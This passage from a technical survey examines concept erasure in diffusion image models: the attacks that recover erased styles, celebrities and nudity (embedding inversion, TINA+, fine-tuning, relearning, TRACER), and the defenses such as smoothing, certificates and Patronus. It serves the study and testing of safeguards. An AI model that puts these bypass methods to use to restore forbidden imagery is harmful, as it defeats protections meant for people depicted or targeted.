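| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Starting noise from the erased model, no prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Starting noise from the original model, no prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

Training against adversarial prompts protected Receler from other prompts and partly from embeddings, but barely from starting noise. UCE's last two results are nearly identical, which makes sense because UCE edits only the response to text. Without a prompt, the erased network behaves much like the original, so starting noise computed on one works on the other.

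Weng and colleagues also propose a defense that, partway through generation, finds the region of the picture most associated with the erased concept and overwrites it with fresh noise. This cut the rate in the fifth row of the table to between 35 and 54 percent. But they computed the starting noise without the defense in place, so the test was static.

### TINA and the untrained network

Working backward through DDIM involves an approximation. Rearranging the sampler's formula gives

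$$z_t = a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

where $a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$, and $b_t$ also depends only on the noise schedule. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut evaluates the network at $z_{t-1}$ instead. Suppose a latent is a single number, $a_t$ is 0.9, $b_t$ is 0.4 and the network's estimate is half its input. Starting from 1, the exact answer is 1.125, but the shortcut gives 1.1, and the sampler turns 1.1 back into 0.978. Over 50 steps such errors add up.

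In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this error by searching at each step for a $z_t$ that satisfies the equation. They used an empty prompt throughout, so the erased response to text did not affect the result. Each attack began with a picture of the erased concept and counted as a success if a classifier found the concept in the regenerated picture. Against STEREO, TINA recovered tench 72 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the best of three other attacks. It recovered Van Gogh's style 44 percent of the time against STEREO and 70 to 80 percent of the time against seven other defenses. Xiang and colleagues called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

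Their follow-up, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows that it is not. They ran the original attack on an untrained network with random weights, and it "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60 percent of cases and Taylor Swift in 88 percent. The standard shortcut scored 48 and 86 percent. For Van Gogh, the untrained network's rate was therefore higher than the STEREO model's 44 percent.

In the extreme case, this happens when a network always estimates zero noise, so each backward step just multiplies the latent by $a_t$. The final "noise" is then $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$, a very faint copy of the picture, and the sampler restores the picture by dividing by the same factors, with no contribution from the network. Xiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their random network, where the latent shrank when it should have grown.

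TINA+ penalizes this shrinkage. If a latent with $D$ entries has received the proper amount of noise, its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_t\rVert^2\right] = \bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

The attack adds a penalty whenever the latent falls far below this length. It also skips the first few backward steps by adding ordinary random noise. With both changes, the success rate on the untrained network fell to zero for Van Gogh and Swift. On erased models, the attack still succeeded 46 to 74 percent of the time for Van Gogh. Against STEREO models with a celebrity erased, it succeeded 94 percent of the time for Swift, 64 for Adam Lambert and 46 for Elon Musk, while five attacks that search for prompts never succeeded.

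### Reconstruction and generation

TINA+ is a much better test than TINA, but it still starts from a picture the attacker already has and returns nearly the same picture, so it doesn't show that the model can produce new pictures.

The starting noise has as many entries as the compressed picture (16,384 for a 512-by-512 image in Stable Diffusion), so it can carry the whole picture. The length penalty constrains only one property of the noise. Image editors also rely on inversion to rebuild photographs of people and places that the model may never have trained on. A model trained on faces in general might well rebuild Swift's face without having learned anything about her. Comparing against the untrained network doesn't rule this out, because that network hasn't learned about faces at all. A more informative control would be a model trained on everything except the concept, like Pham and colleagues'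 model without zeros.

Xiang and colleagues also found that the starting noises for four erased objects looked alike, but the signals they caused inside the network formed separate clusters, one per object. This evidence is suggestive, though the clusters might reflect differences in shape and background that any trained network would pick up.

Embedding inversion gives better evidence than starting noise that an erased model can still generate new pictures of a concept. A single vector of 768 numbers, combined with fresh random noise each time, produced 500 different pictures of an object. Pham and colleagues also placed recovered concepts in new scenes, and the erased models generated these about as well as the original model. Someone who wants new forbidden pictures gains a lot from such a vector and very little from a starting noise that reproduces one picture. Starting noise matters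 more for an image-editing service, where users upload a picture and ask for changes.

This suggests a way to tell a blocked input from removed knowledge. For a given attack and search budget, compare the erased model with a similar model that never learned the concept:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ASR}_{\text{erased}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{never learned}}$$

A large gap means the erased model is contributing something it learned about the concept. A gap near zero for one attack could just mean the attack is weak, so a claim of removal should rest on small gaps under several strong attacks. The model must also still draw other things properly, since a ruined model would show small gaps too. With the untrained network as a stand-in for the second model, TINA's gap for Van Gogh on STEREO is −16 percentage points, and TINA+'s is 46. TINA+'s gap would probably shrink with a better control, but nobody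 seems to have measured by how much. Another useful comparison would be how quickly further training restores the concept.

### How the newest erasure methods score

Some recent methods block the input by design. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) retrain only the first block of the text encoder, so that prompts naming the concept produce random or harmless embeddings. Because the denoising network is unchanged, the edit takes little compute and the same edited encoder works in FLUX models, but an attacker with tampering access can undo the erasure by restoring the original encoder. Lee and colleagues tested the method against Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk, all of which search for text prompts.

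Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, take the opposite approach and retrain the model's behavior without a prompt as well. They pair each picture of the concept with an edited version that lacks it, such as a Van Gogh painting and a realistic rendering of the same scene. If $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the first picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ is the clean latent of the second, the training target is

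$$\epsilon^* = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is the noise estimate that would make the model's predicted clean picture equal the edited version. The model learns to output this estimate with both the original prompt and an empty one. Another loss term keeps its estimates for the edited pictures close to the original model's.

The table shows the results for Van Gogh's style. The third column gives the best of five attacks that search for prompts.

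| Model | Named in the prompt (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Embedding inversion (%) | TINA+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, nothing erased | 76 | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 40 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training against adversarial prompts can leave a model open to other kinds of attack. Prompt attacks almost never beat AdvUnlearn, which uses such training, but embedding inversion succeeded 44 percent of the time.

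The 8 percent for ESD seems to conflict with Pham and colleagues' results, in which human raters found that inversion restored erased styles well. This may be because the search in the TINA experiments often learned Van Gogh's face instead of his style, and produced portraits of the painter that a style classifier did not count as examples of that style.

VisualErase's scores of zero are impressive, particularly because its pictures of other things were nearly as good as the original model's. The most successful of the seven attacks reached 8 percent for Taylor Swift and 0.1 percent for nudity. The nudity figure is not comparable with earlier ones, because Xiang and colleagues used a vision-language model to detect nudity. They found that NudeNet, the usual detector, often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. The TINA+ tests relied on NudeNet, so their average success rate of 92 percent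 for nudity may be too high.

Even a perfect score here would not show that the knowledge is gone. To turn a Van Gogh into a realistic scene, a network probably has to recognize the style first, so VisualErase may have only taught the network to avoid the style under an empty prompt too, without removing any knowledge of it. TINA+ also attacks with an empty prompt, one of the two conditions VisualErase trains on. An attacker who knew this could search for an embedding and a starting noise together. The published tests, which come from the group that developed both TINA+ and VisualErase, cover the two searches only separately.

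## Smoothing and statistical certificates

Several attacks had a zero success rate against VisualErase, but a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proven limit that applies even to attacks not yet invented, as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have tried two kinds on models with erased concepts. Smoothing combines the results from many noisy copies of an input and limits how much a small change to that input can alter the combined result. Statistical certificates sample many inputs and limit how often, on average, the model draws the erased concept. So far, neither kind limits an attacker who can search freely for a prompt.

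### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To label an input $x$, it makes many copies with different random noise, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\left(f(x+G) = c\right), \qquad G \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

$G$ is Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, added independently to every entry of $x$. Suppose the most common label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a change to $x$ cannot alter the winner if its $\ell_2$ length is below

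$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With two labels and noise of size 0.5, $R$ is 0.42 when one label gets 80 percent of the votes and 1.16 when it gets 99 percent.

The proof relies on overlap. If the attacker shifts $x$ by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but a short shift leaves the old and new clouds mostly overlapping. With two labels, the classifier that loses the most votes is one with a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the original label keeps a share of

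$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The argument assumes nothing about $f$, so it works for networks of any size. In practice the defender has to estimate the vote shares from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

The guaranteed distances are short. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for 49 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12 percent at a radius of 3. A change of length 1 can alter one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 100 pixels by 25 levels each. The noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, to 67 percent for the classifier with the least noise and 44 percent for the one with the most.

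Average radii can be misleading too. $R$ grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1, so a few very easy pictures can dominate the average. In *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers stop using this metric.

Prompts are harder to smooth than pictures because text has no direct equivalent of adding a little Gaussian noise, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) presents a certificate for LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier that reads text and pictures together. The certificate covers limited changes to both at once. In tests on text-picture pairs that were harmless separately but unsafe together, the guaranteed radius for the picture was only modestly smaller than when the certificate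 covered the picture alone.

### Medians for outputs that are numbers

An image generator's denoising network returns numbers, so there is nothing to vote on. Averaging the noisy outputs works poorly, because one extreme value can move the average a long way. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, used the median instead. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy outputs fall, so that $h_{0.5}$ is the median. For every change $\delta$ shorter than $r$,

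$$h_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

The median after the attack therefore lies between two percentiles that the defender can estimate without knowing the attack.

Suppose nine noisy copies give these outputs: 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.35, 0.37, 0.40 and 2.50. The median is 0.34, but the one extreme value raises the average to 0.58. Treat the nine values as the full distribution. If the attacker can move the input by half the noise size, $r/\sigma$ is 0.5 and the two percentiles are the 31st and the 69th. These are the third and seventh values, so the attacker can move the median no lower than 0.31 and no higher than 0.37. If the attacker can move the input by twice the noise size, the percentiles are the 2nd and the 98th. The limits are then 0.28 and 2.50, the lowest and highest outputs, so they barely constrain the attacker.

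A real certificate needs far more than nine copies. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 for each picture, so their object detector needed 2,000 times as much computation. Even without an attack, its average precision, a combined score for finding the right objects in the right places, fell from 48.7 to 32.0 percent. They could guarantee only 4.2 percent under attack.

An actual attack within the same limit reduced the share of objects found by 1.1 percent, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that their bound was probably quite loose. They may be right, but the attack took only 20 steps and averaged its gradient over five noise draws, so a stronger attack could well have reduced the share further.

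### Smoothing the prompts of an erased model

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that adding safety guidance to a model to keep attackers from recovering an erased concept often helps little and sometimes weakens the defense. This is probably because the model no longer connects the words of a negative prompt with the concept, so it cannot compute the right direction to subtract. Replacing the words with embeddings found by inversion consistently improved guidance against nudity and violence.

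Another option is to smooth the erased model. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Median Smoothing*, treat protection against adversarial prompts as a problem of keeping a numerical output stable, which lets them apply median smoothing. Equal noise on every token would spoil harmless parts of a prompt, so they add more noise to tokens closely related to the erased concept and less to unrelated ones. In their experiments, this made erased models more robust than the baseline defenses did, while preserving the models' usefulness and speed.

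Speed is a serious problem for the plain method. A picture made in 50 steps with ordinary guidance takes 100 runs of the denoising network. With 2,000 noisy copies per run, it would take 200,000. Han and colleagues therefore also developed versions that work at the text-encoding stage, which comes before the denoising loop. However, a bound on the text encoder's output does not by itself limit the image that the denoising network produces from it.

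Varying the noise also changes what smoothing can guarantee. Suppose token $i$ gets noise of size $\sigma_i$ and the attacker changes its embedding by $\delta_i$. Dividing each token's numbers by $\sigma_i$ turns this into the ordinary case, in which the ratio $r/\sigma$ becomes

$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

A change of length 1 to a token with noise of size 2 gives a $\rho$ of 0.5, which keeps the median between the 31st and 69th percentiles. The same change to a token with noise of size 0.5 gives a $\rho$ of 2 and the nearly useless limits from the example above. The guarantee is weakest for the tokens the defense treats as harmless, so an attacker would try to express the concept through those.

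This calculation also assumes that the noise levels stay the same when the prompt changes. Cohen and colleagues fix $\sigma$ in advance for all inputs. If the defense chooses the noise based on the prompt, an attacker can influence it by rewording the prompt, and the standard proof does not cover that case.

Even a valid bound would cover only small changes to an embedding. Attacks such as P4D and Ring-A-Bell replace whole words, so the new prompt's embedding may be far from the old one. The bound can also keep a noise estimate within a range, but someone would still have to show that every value in that range leads to a harmless image.

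Noise may still stop attacks that fall outside the bound, but only testing can show whether it does. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covers four defenses that use random noise or masking to protect text classifiers and multimodal chatbots. No published attack is designed to break any of the four by working back through the defense, as researchers did with DiffPure.

### Success keeps rising with the budget

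Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, began with the weakness of ordinary attack tests. They used three defended versions of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few denoising steps. One had sexual content erased from its weights by ESD, another by UCE, and the third used TraSCE, which steers generation away from such content. They attacked all three with MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell, repeating each test with five random seeds.

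| Defense | Success at 100 queries (%) | Success at 10,000 queries (%) | Highest seed at 10,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| UCE | 0 | 65 | 80 |
| TraSCE | 0 | 60 | 80 |

A test limited to 100 queries would have made three defenses look perfect. At 10,000 queries, none of the curves had levelled off, and the results for different seeds had moved further apart.

A very small chance of success per query is enough to produce such a curve. If each query independently has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and an attack succeeds when at least one query works, the success rate is 1 percent after 100 queries, 10 percent after 1,000, 65 percent after 10,000 and almost 100 percent after 100,000.

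### Certifying an average

Mansi and colleagues conclude that a test should produce a number that does not depend on how long somebody searched. Their certificate starts with prompts about the erased concept and moves each prompt's embedding along a direction associated with that concept. A classifier checks whether the moved embedding still expresses the concept. If it does, the erased model generates an image from it, and a second classifier checks the image.

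The bound adds up everything that could hide a failure:

$$B = a + b + e_1 + e_2 + m$$

Here $a$ is the share of moved embeddings in which the embedding classifier no longer finds the concept. The certificate conservatively counts all of these as failures. Among pictures drawn from confirmed embeddings, $b$ is the share that show the concept. The error rates of the embedding and picture classifiers are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $m$ allows for sampling error.

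The sampling allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the chance of underestimating a rate by more than $t$ below $\beta$, it is enough to take

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2t^2}$$

independent samples. Mansi and colleagues chose margins of 0.5 percentage points for the two embedding measurements and 1.5 points for the two picture measurements. That took 138,156 embeddings and 12,270 pictures per concept, and gave a total margin of 4 points at 99 percent confidence.

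For violence on SDXL-Turbo, a larger model with nothing erased, the sum was 26.8 + 15.8 + 13.4 + 13.7 + 4.0 = 73.7 percent. Only 15.8 points come from pictures in which the classifier found violence. The other 57.9 points allow for unconfirmed embeddings, classifier mistakes and sampling error, so the true rate could be far below 73.7 percent.

Mansi and colleagues then certified six erasure methods on two models, for artists' styles, celebrities and a group of unsafe categories (hate, sexual content and violence). The bounds averaged 16.2 percentage points above the measured attack success rates, and the researchers interpret this gap as risk that the attacks missed. But an upper bound that includes allowances for error would usually exceed a measured rate even if the attacks had missed nothing.

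The 16.2-point gap is also an average over every attack, including weak ones. Counting only the strongest attack in each of the 36 combinations of model, method and category, the average gap is about 11 points, and half of the combinations have a gap below 4 points. The largest gaps were for celebrities. With the SSD method on SD-Turbo, for example, the best attack succeeded 13.3 percent of the time, while the bound was 65.2 percent.

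Some of the bounds look too low. On SD-Turbo, the classifiers had accuracies of 94.2 and 93.1 percent, so their error rates add up to 12.7 points. With the sampling margin, the bound should be at least 16.7 percent even if the model never generated the concept. Yet the published bounds for UCE are 5.1 percent for styles and 5.3 percent for celebrities. Either the classifiers were much more accurate on these concepts than on average, or the published bounds leave out classifier error.

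### Whether the bound limits an attacker

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds for every change within the radius, including the one a perfect attacker would choose. Mansi and colleagues describe their bound as uniform over a neighborhood of embeddings, but by their own definition it limits an average:

$$P_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,\xi}\left(\text{the picture shows the concept}\right) \le B$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the tester draws embeddings, and $\xi$ is the generator's random noise. An attacker doesn't draw from $\mathcal{D}$. To limit an attacker who can pick any embedding in the neighborhood, the bound would have to cover the worst one:

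$$\max_{x}\; P_{\xi}\left(\text{the picture shows the concept}\right) \le B$$

A model could satisfy an average bound of 5 percent by always generating the concept from 5 percent of the embeddings and never from the rest. An attacker who picked embeddings at random would then have a 99 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries, without any optimization. To limit an attacker with 10,000 independent tries to a 50 percent chance, the success rate per try would have to be about 0.007 percent, and the certificate's sampling margin alone is more than 500 times that.

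The neighborhood is also narrow. The tester moves each embedding along only one direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and stays near the point where the classifier stops finding the concept. Many of the tested embeddings therefore express the concept only weakly, whereas Ring-A-Bell strengthens it.

All the embeddings come from 600 prompts per concept, with about 230 variations of each. As Mansi and colleagues argue, Hoeffding's inequality allows reusing prompts because it requires independent draws, not different prompts. But the result covers only the neighborhoods of those 600 prompts. For a claim about new prompts of the same kind, 600 independent examples would give a margin of about 7 points for each measurement, instead of 0.5 or 1.5.

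In 4 of the 36 combinations, an ordinary attack did better than the certified bound. Mansi and colleagues attribute this to nearly meaningless prompts, which their steering direction misses and which they call unrealistic. Calling them unrealistic is a weak defense of a security claim, since attackers have no reason to write sensible prompts. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the attack prompts came from outside the distribution it covers.

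Embedding inversion goes further outside it. The table compares the bounds for unsafe content on SD-Turbo with a separate test in *BARRIER* (2026) of Pham and colleagues' inversion attack. MACE is another method that edits the weights.

| Erasure method | Best of three prompt attacks (%) | Certified bound (%) | Embedding inversion, nudity only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.4 | 20.8 | 86.3 |
| UCE | 48.3 | 49.2 | 70.5 |
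| MACE | 25.0 | 21.9 | 66.3 |

The last column is not directly comparable, because the test setup differed and the bounds average over hate, sexual content and violence. Still, gaps this large suggest that a white-box attacker can do much better than the certified rate.

The certificate is more useful for comparing erasure methods. It takes 25 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 114 minutes for P4D, and reports its sampling error, which most attack tests leave out. A developer could run it alongside strong attacks.

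Both kinds of certificate also assume that the model runs as the developer built it. An attacker with tampering access can delete the code that adds the noise. If they fine-tune the weights, Mansi and colleagues' bound for the original model does not apply to the altered one. A developer could compute a new bound, but only with access to the altered copy.

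## Defenses meant to survive fine-tuning of released weights

Developers who release an image model have to protect it before the first download, because they cannot improve the defense in copies that people already have. Anyone with a copy can train it on whatever pictures they like, for as long as they like, and go back to the downloaded file if a run goes badly.

Let $\theta$ be the released weights and $A_n(\theta)$ the weights after $n$ training steps of some attack $A$. What matters is the attack success rate of the altered model,

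$$\text{ASR}\left(A_n(\theta)\right)$$

and the attacker chooses both $A$ and $n$ after seeing $\theta$. No defense can keep this rate low for every $n$. As Casper and colleagues argue, it can at best make the attack expensive, so its developers need to report how many examples and training steps it withstands.

### Harmless fine-tuning can bring concepts back

Fine-tuning can bring back erased concepts even when nobody is attacking the model. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on harmless pictures of the same general kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, it fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often automatic classifiers recognized the erased celebrities or objects in the generated pictures.

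| Erasure method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning (%) | Celebrities, after (%) | Objects, before fine-tuning (%) | Objects, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

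When MACE had erased only ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing them back. Some fine-tuned models also drew erased objects that were not in the prompt, such as a car when the prompt was for an airplane.

UCE barely changed after fine-tuning. However, embedding inversion often recovers the erased concepts from UCE models, so this stability doesn't show that UCE had removed them. UCE was also stable on unsafe content, where a classifier flagged 65 percent of pictures before fine-tuning and 67 percent afterwards, but it had erased little of that content to begin with.

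To look for a cause, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a much simpler model, in which the network is a single matrix $W$ that estimates the noise as $Wz_t$. Suppose erasure has wiped out everything $W$ does in certain directions, so that $PW = 0$, where $P$ projects onto those directions. The gradient of the usual training loss in those directions is then

$$P\,\nabla_W L = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P$$

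This formula does not depend on the fine-tuning pictures. The network has to estimate noise in every direction, so training starts to refill the erased directions whatever the pictures show. (Suriyakumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the same gradient, which they express in terms of the overlap between the erased directions and the fine-tuning data.) But refilling a direction does not necessarily recover the concept, so the simple model explains why erasure is unstable better than it explains why the same faces return.

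Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tried to make erasure last by choosing which weights to edit. They found that ordinary fine-tuning changes some attention heads very little. When they fine-tuned erased models, those heads' outputs also ended up closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs did. Their method, SHACE, freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so the edit can only change other weights.

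In the main test, the concept of guns was erased from the model, which was then fine-tuned on four photographs of a dog. With ESD as the erasure method, fine-tuning raised the share of ordinary prompts that produced a gun from 2 to 24 percent. The next table gives the results for versions of SHACE that froze different heads.

| Heads frozen during erasure | Ordinary prompts, before (%) | Ordinary prompts, after (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk, before (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk, after (%) |
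|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34 | 4 | 44 |
| 30 most stable | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 30 at random | 2 | 4 | 34 | 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 | 4 | 28 | 38 |

Freezing heads helped a lot, but the choice of heads made little difference on ordinary prompts. Choosing the most stable heads gave better protection against UnlearnDiffAtk, mainly because that version had erased guns more thoroughly before the fine-tuning. Stability may therefore explain less of the improvement than Li, Xiong and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that edit weights, offers no general guarantee against someone who trains the model on the erased concept itself.

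*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a way to make it harder for fine-tuning to restore a concept already erased from a model. The method uses visually similar concepts to find the gradient directions most likely to restore the erased one, then restricts fine-tuning along those directions. If this restriction has to run during the user's own fine-tuning, it would protect a careful user from restoring the concept by accident, but an attacker could leave it out.

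### Patronus: a decoder that blanks unsafe pictures

Patronus is a defense against people who deliberately train a model on forbidden pictures. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls them white-box adversaries, but in this report's terms they have tampering access. The defense changes two parts of Stable Diffusion, the decoder and the denoising network.

Patronus builds its output filter into the decoder, which an attacker can't simply leave out. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the encoder and $\mathcal{D}$ the decoder. Training lowers

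$$\frac{1}{|X_b|}\sum_{x\in X_b}\lVert \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x)) - x\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|X_u|}\sum_{x\in X_u}\lVert V(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))) - V(0)\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the decoder reproduce harmless pictures $X_b$ accurately. The second makes its output for unsafe pictures $X_u$ resemble a blank image. $V$ stands for the features a standard image classifier computes, and comparing features instead of pixels did less damage to harmless pictures. Latents from the denoising network differ somewhat from latents of real photographs, so the developers captioned their pictures, had the model generate latents from the captions, and trained the decoder on those too.

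An attacker could simply retrain the decoder, so a second stage of training tries to make both parts hard to fine-tune. It works like adversarial training for classifiers, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the picture. In each round, the program copies the model, picks a training recipe at random and fine-tunes the copy on unsafe pictures for 20 steps. It then updates the original weights so that the copy would have failed:

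$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\sum_{k=1}^{20}\nabla_{\theta_k} R(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the copy after $k$ steps, and $R$ is small if the copy still produces useless output from unsafe material. To save memory, Patronus takes the gradient at the copy and applies it directly to the original, whereas an exact update would require tracing how each change to $\theta$ affects the whole simulated attack. Another loss term keeps harmless pictures intact.

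Without any fine-tuning, the defended model produced unsafe pictures for 1 to 3 percent of prompts from three attack collections, compared with 40 to 85 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts were fixed, so this was a static test.

To test resistance to fine-tuning, the developers trained each defended model on 200 captioned unsafe pictures and measured how well its output matched unsafe prompts. A blank image scored about 16. ESD reached 32.5 after a single step, and SafeGen, another method that changes the denoising network, reached 34.2 within ten. The developers judged that ESD failed after about two steps and SafeGen after about ten. Patronus stayed at around 17.5. It resisted fine-tuning with up to 500 steps and 2,000 pictures, then occasionally produced unsafe images.

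Resisting 500 steps after training against only 20 is a real improvement on earlier defenses, but 500 steps is still a small attack budget. Pham and colleagues' search for a single embedding usually took 1,000 steps, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

Some of the tests behind the claim also look weak. To test the decoder, the developers compared five standard optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. With the best one, the error on unsafe pictures fell from 0.41 to 0.019 in 50 steps. The attack had not fully succeeded, since an undefended decoder's error is around 0.003, but the error was still falling when the published figures stop, and had dropped by about 40 percent in the last ten steps. The developers also tested different training speeds, evidently with an optimizer that had made little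 progress, because one row of those results is identical to that optimizer's. Testing those speeds with the best optimizer would have been more informative.

The LoRA tests, which freeze the network and train a small set of added weights, are hard to interpret for a different reason. On the protected denoising network, the error stayed above 1.0 at every LoRA size tried. A network that always outputs zero, as Patronus trains it to do for unsafe pictures, has an error of about 1, because the noise has an average square of 1 per entry. The LoRA runs had therefore learned practically nothing. Either the defense is very strong against LoRA, or the attack needed better tuning.

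### Putting the original parts back

The developers also considered an attacker who knows how Patronus works. To test the decoder, they assumed that this attacker had already defeated the protected denoising network, so they paired the protected decoder with the original network. To test the denoising network, they paired the protected version with the original decoder. They never tested the original decoder and original denoising network together, which, with the text encoder that Patronus leaves unchanged, make up ordinary Stable Diffusion.

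An attacker can get the unprotected model without any training, because the original weights are public. Li, Pang and colleagues mention that a determined attacker could throw away the protected weights and train from scratch, but downloading the old ones takes far less effort. Patronus could make an attacker's work harder only if the developer had never released the unprotected version. Both the denoising network and the decoder would also need to be new. If a company trained a new denoising network but started from a public decoder, an attacker could swap the original decoder back in and would have only the denoising network's protection left to defeat.

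The same problem limits what relearning attacks prove about erasure. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, trained erased models toward the target

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\phi(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \eta\left[\epsilon_\phi(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\phi(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the original model. This is ESD's training target with the sign reversed. The attack needs the erased weights, the original weights and the name of the concept, but no collection of example pictures, because the original model generates them. Averaged over six erasure methods, it raised the success rate for explicit nudity from 8.6 to 40.3 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 7.6 to 50.5 percent on FLUX.1-dev, whose architecture is quite different.

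This attack requires the original model, which can already draw the concept, so an attacker gains from it only if the erased version has some other improvement they want to keep. Because the original model acts as a teacher throughout the attack, a success does not show that the erased model had retained the concept.

### Reading the erased concept from the edit

Attackers who want to recover an erased concept usually have to know what it was. They can easily guess that nudity was erased, but a company might erase a list of private individuals without publishing their names. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that attackers can work out such a list from the edit. Their method, TRACER, requires the edited weights, the public weights from before the edit, and a list of candidate words that includes the erased ones. It works without knowledge of the erasure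 method and without generating images.

TRACER first subtracts the old weights from the new ones. For one edited matrix with difference $\Delta W$, it computes $G = \Delta W^\top \Delta W$, which shows how strongly the edit affects each input direction. It then measures how much of the edit a set of words $S$ accounts for:

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_S\, G\, P_S)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

$P_S$ projects onto the space spanned by the words' embeddings, and the trace, tr, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries.

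In the earlier two-number example, UCE erased "dragon", with embedding (1, 0), by changing a row of weights from (3, 1) to (0, 1). The difference is (−3, 0), so $G$ has a single nonzero entry, 9. "Dragon" accounts for all of it and "castle", at (0, 1), for none. A related word such as "wyvern", at (0.8, 0.6), accounts for 64 percent. TRACER picks "dragon" first, then looks for the word that accounts for most of what is left. Here nothing is left, so it doesn't wrongly report "wyvern" as well. With real models the remainder is never exactly zero, so TRACER estimates the number of erased concepts from a sharp drop in how far the best remaining word stands out.

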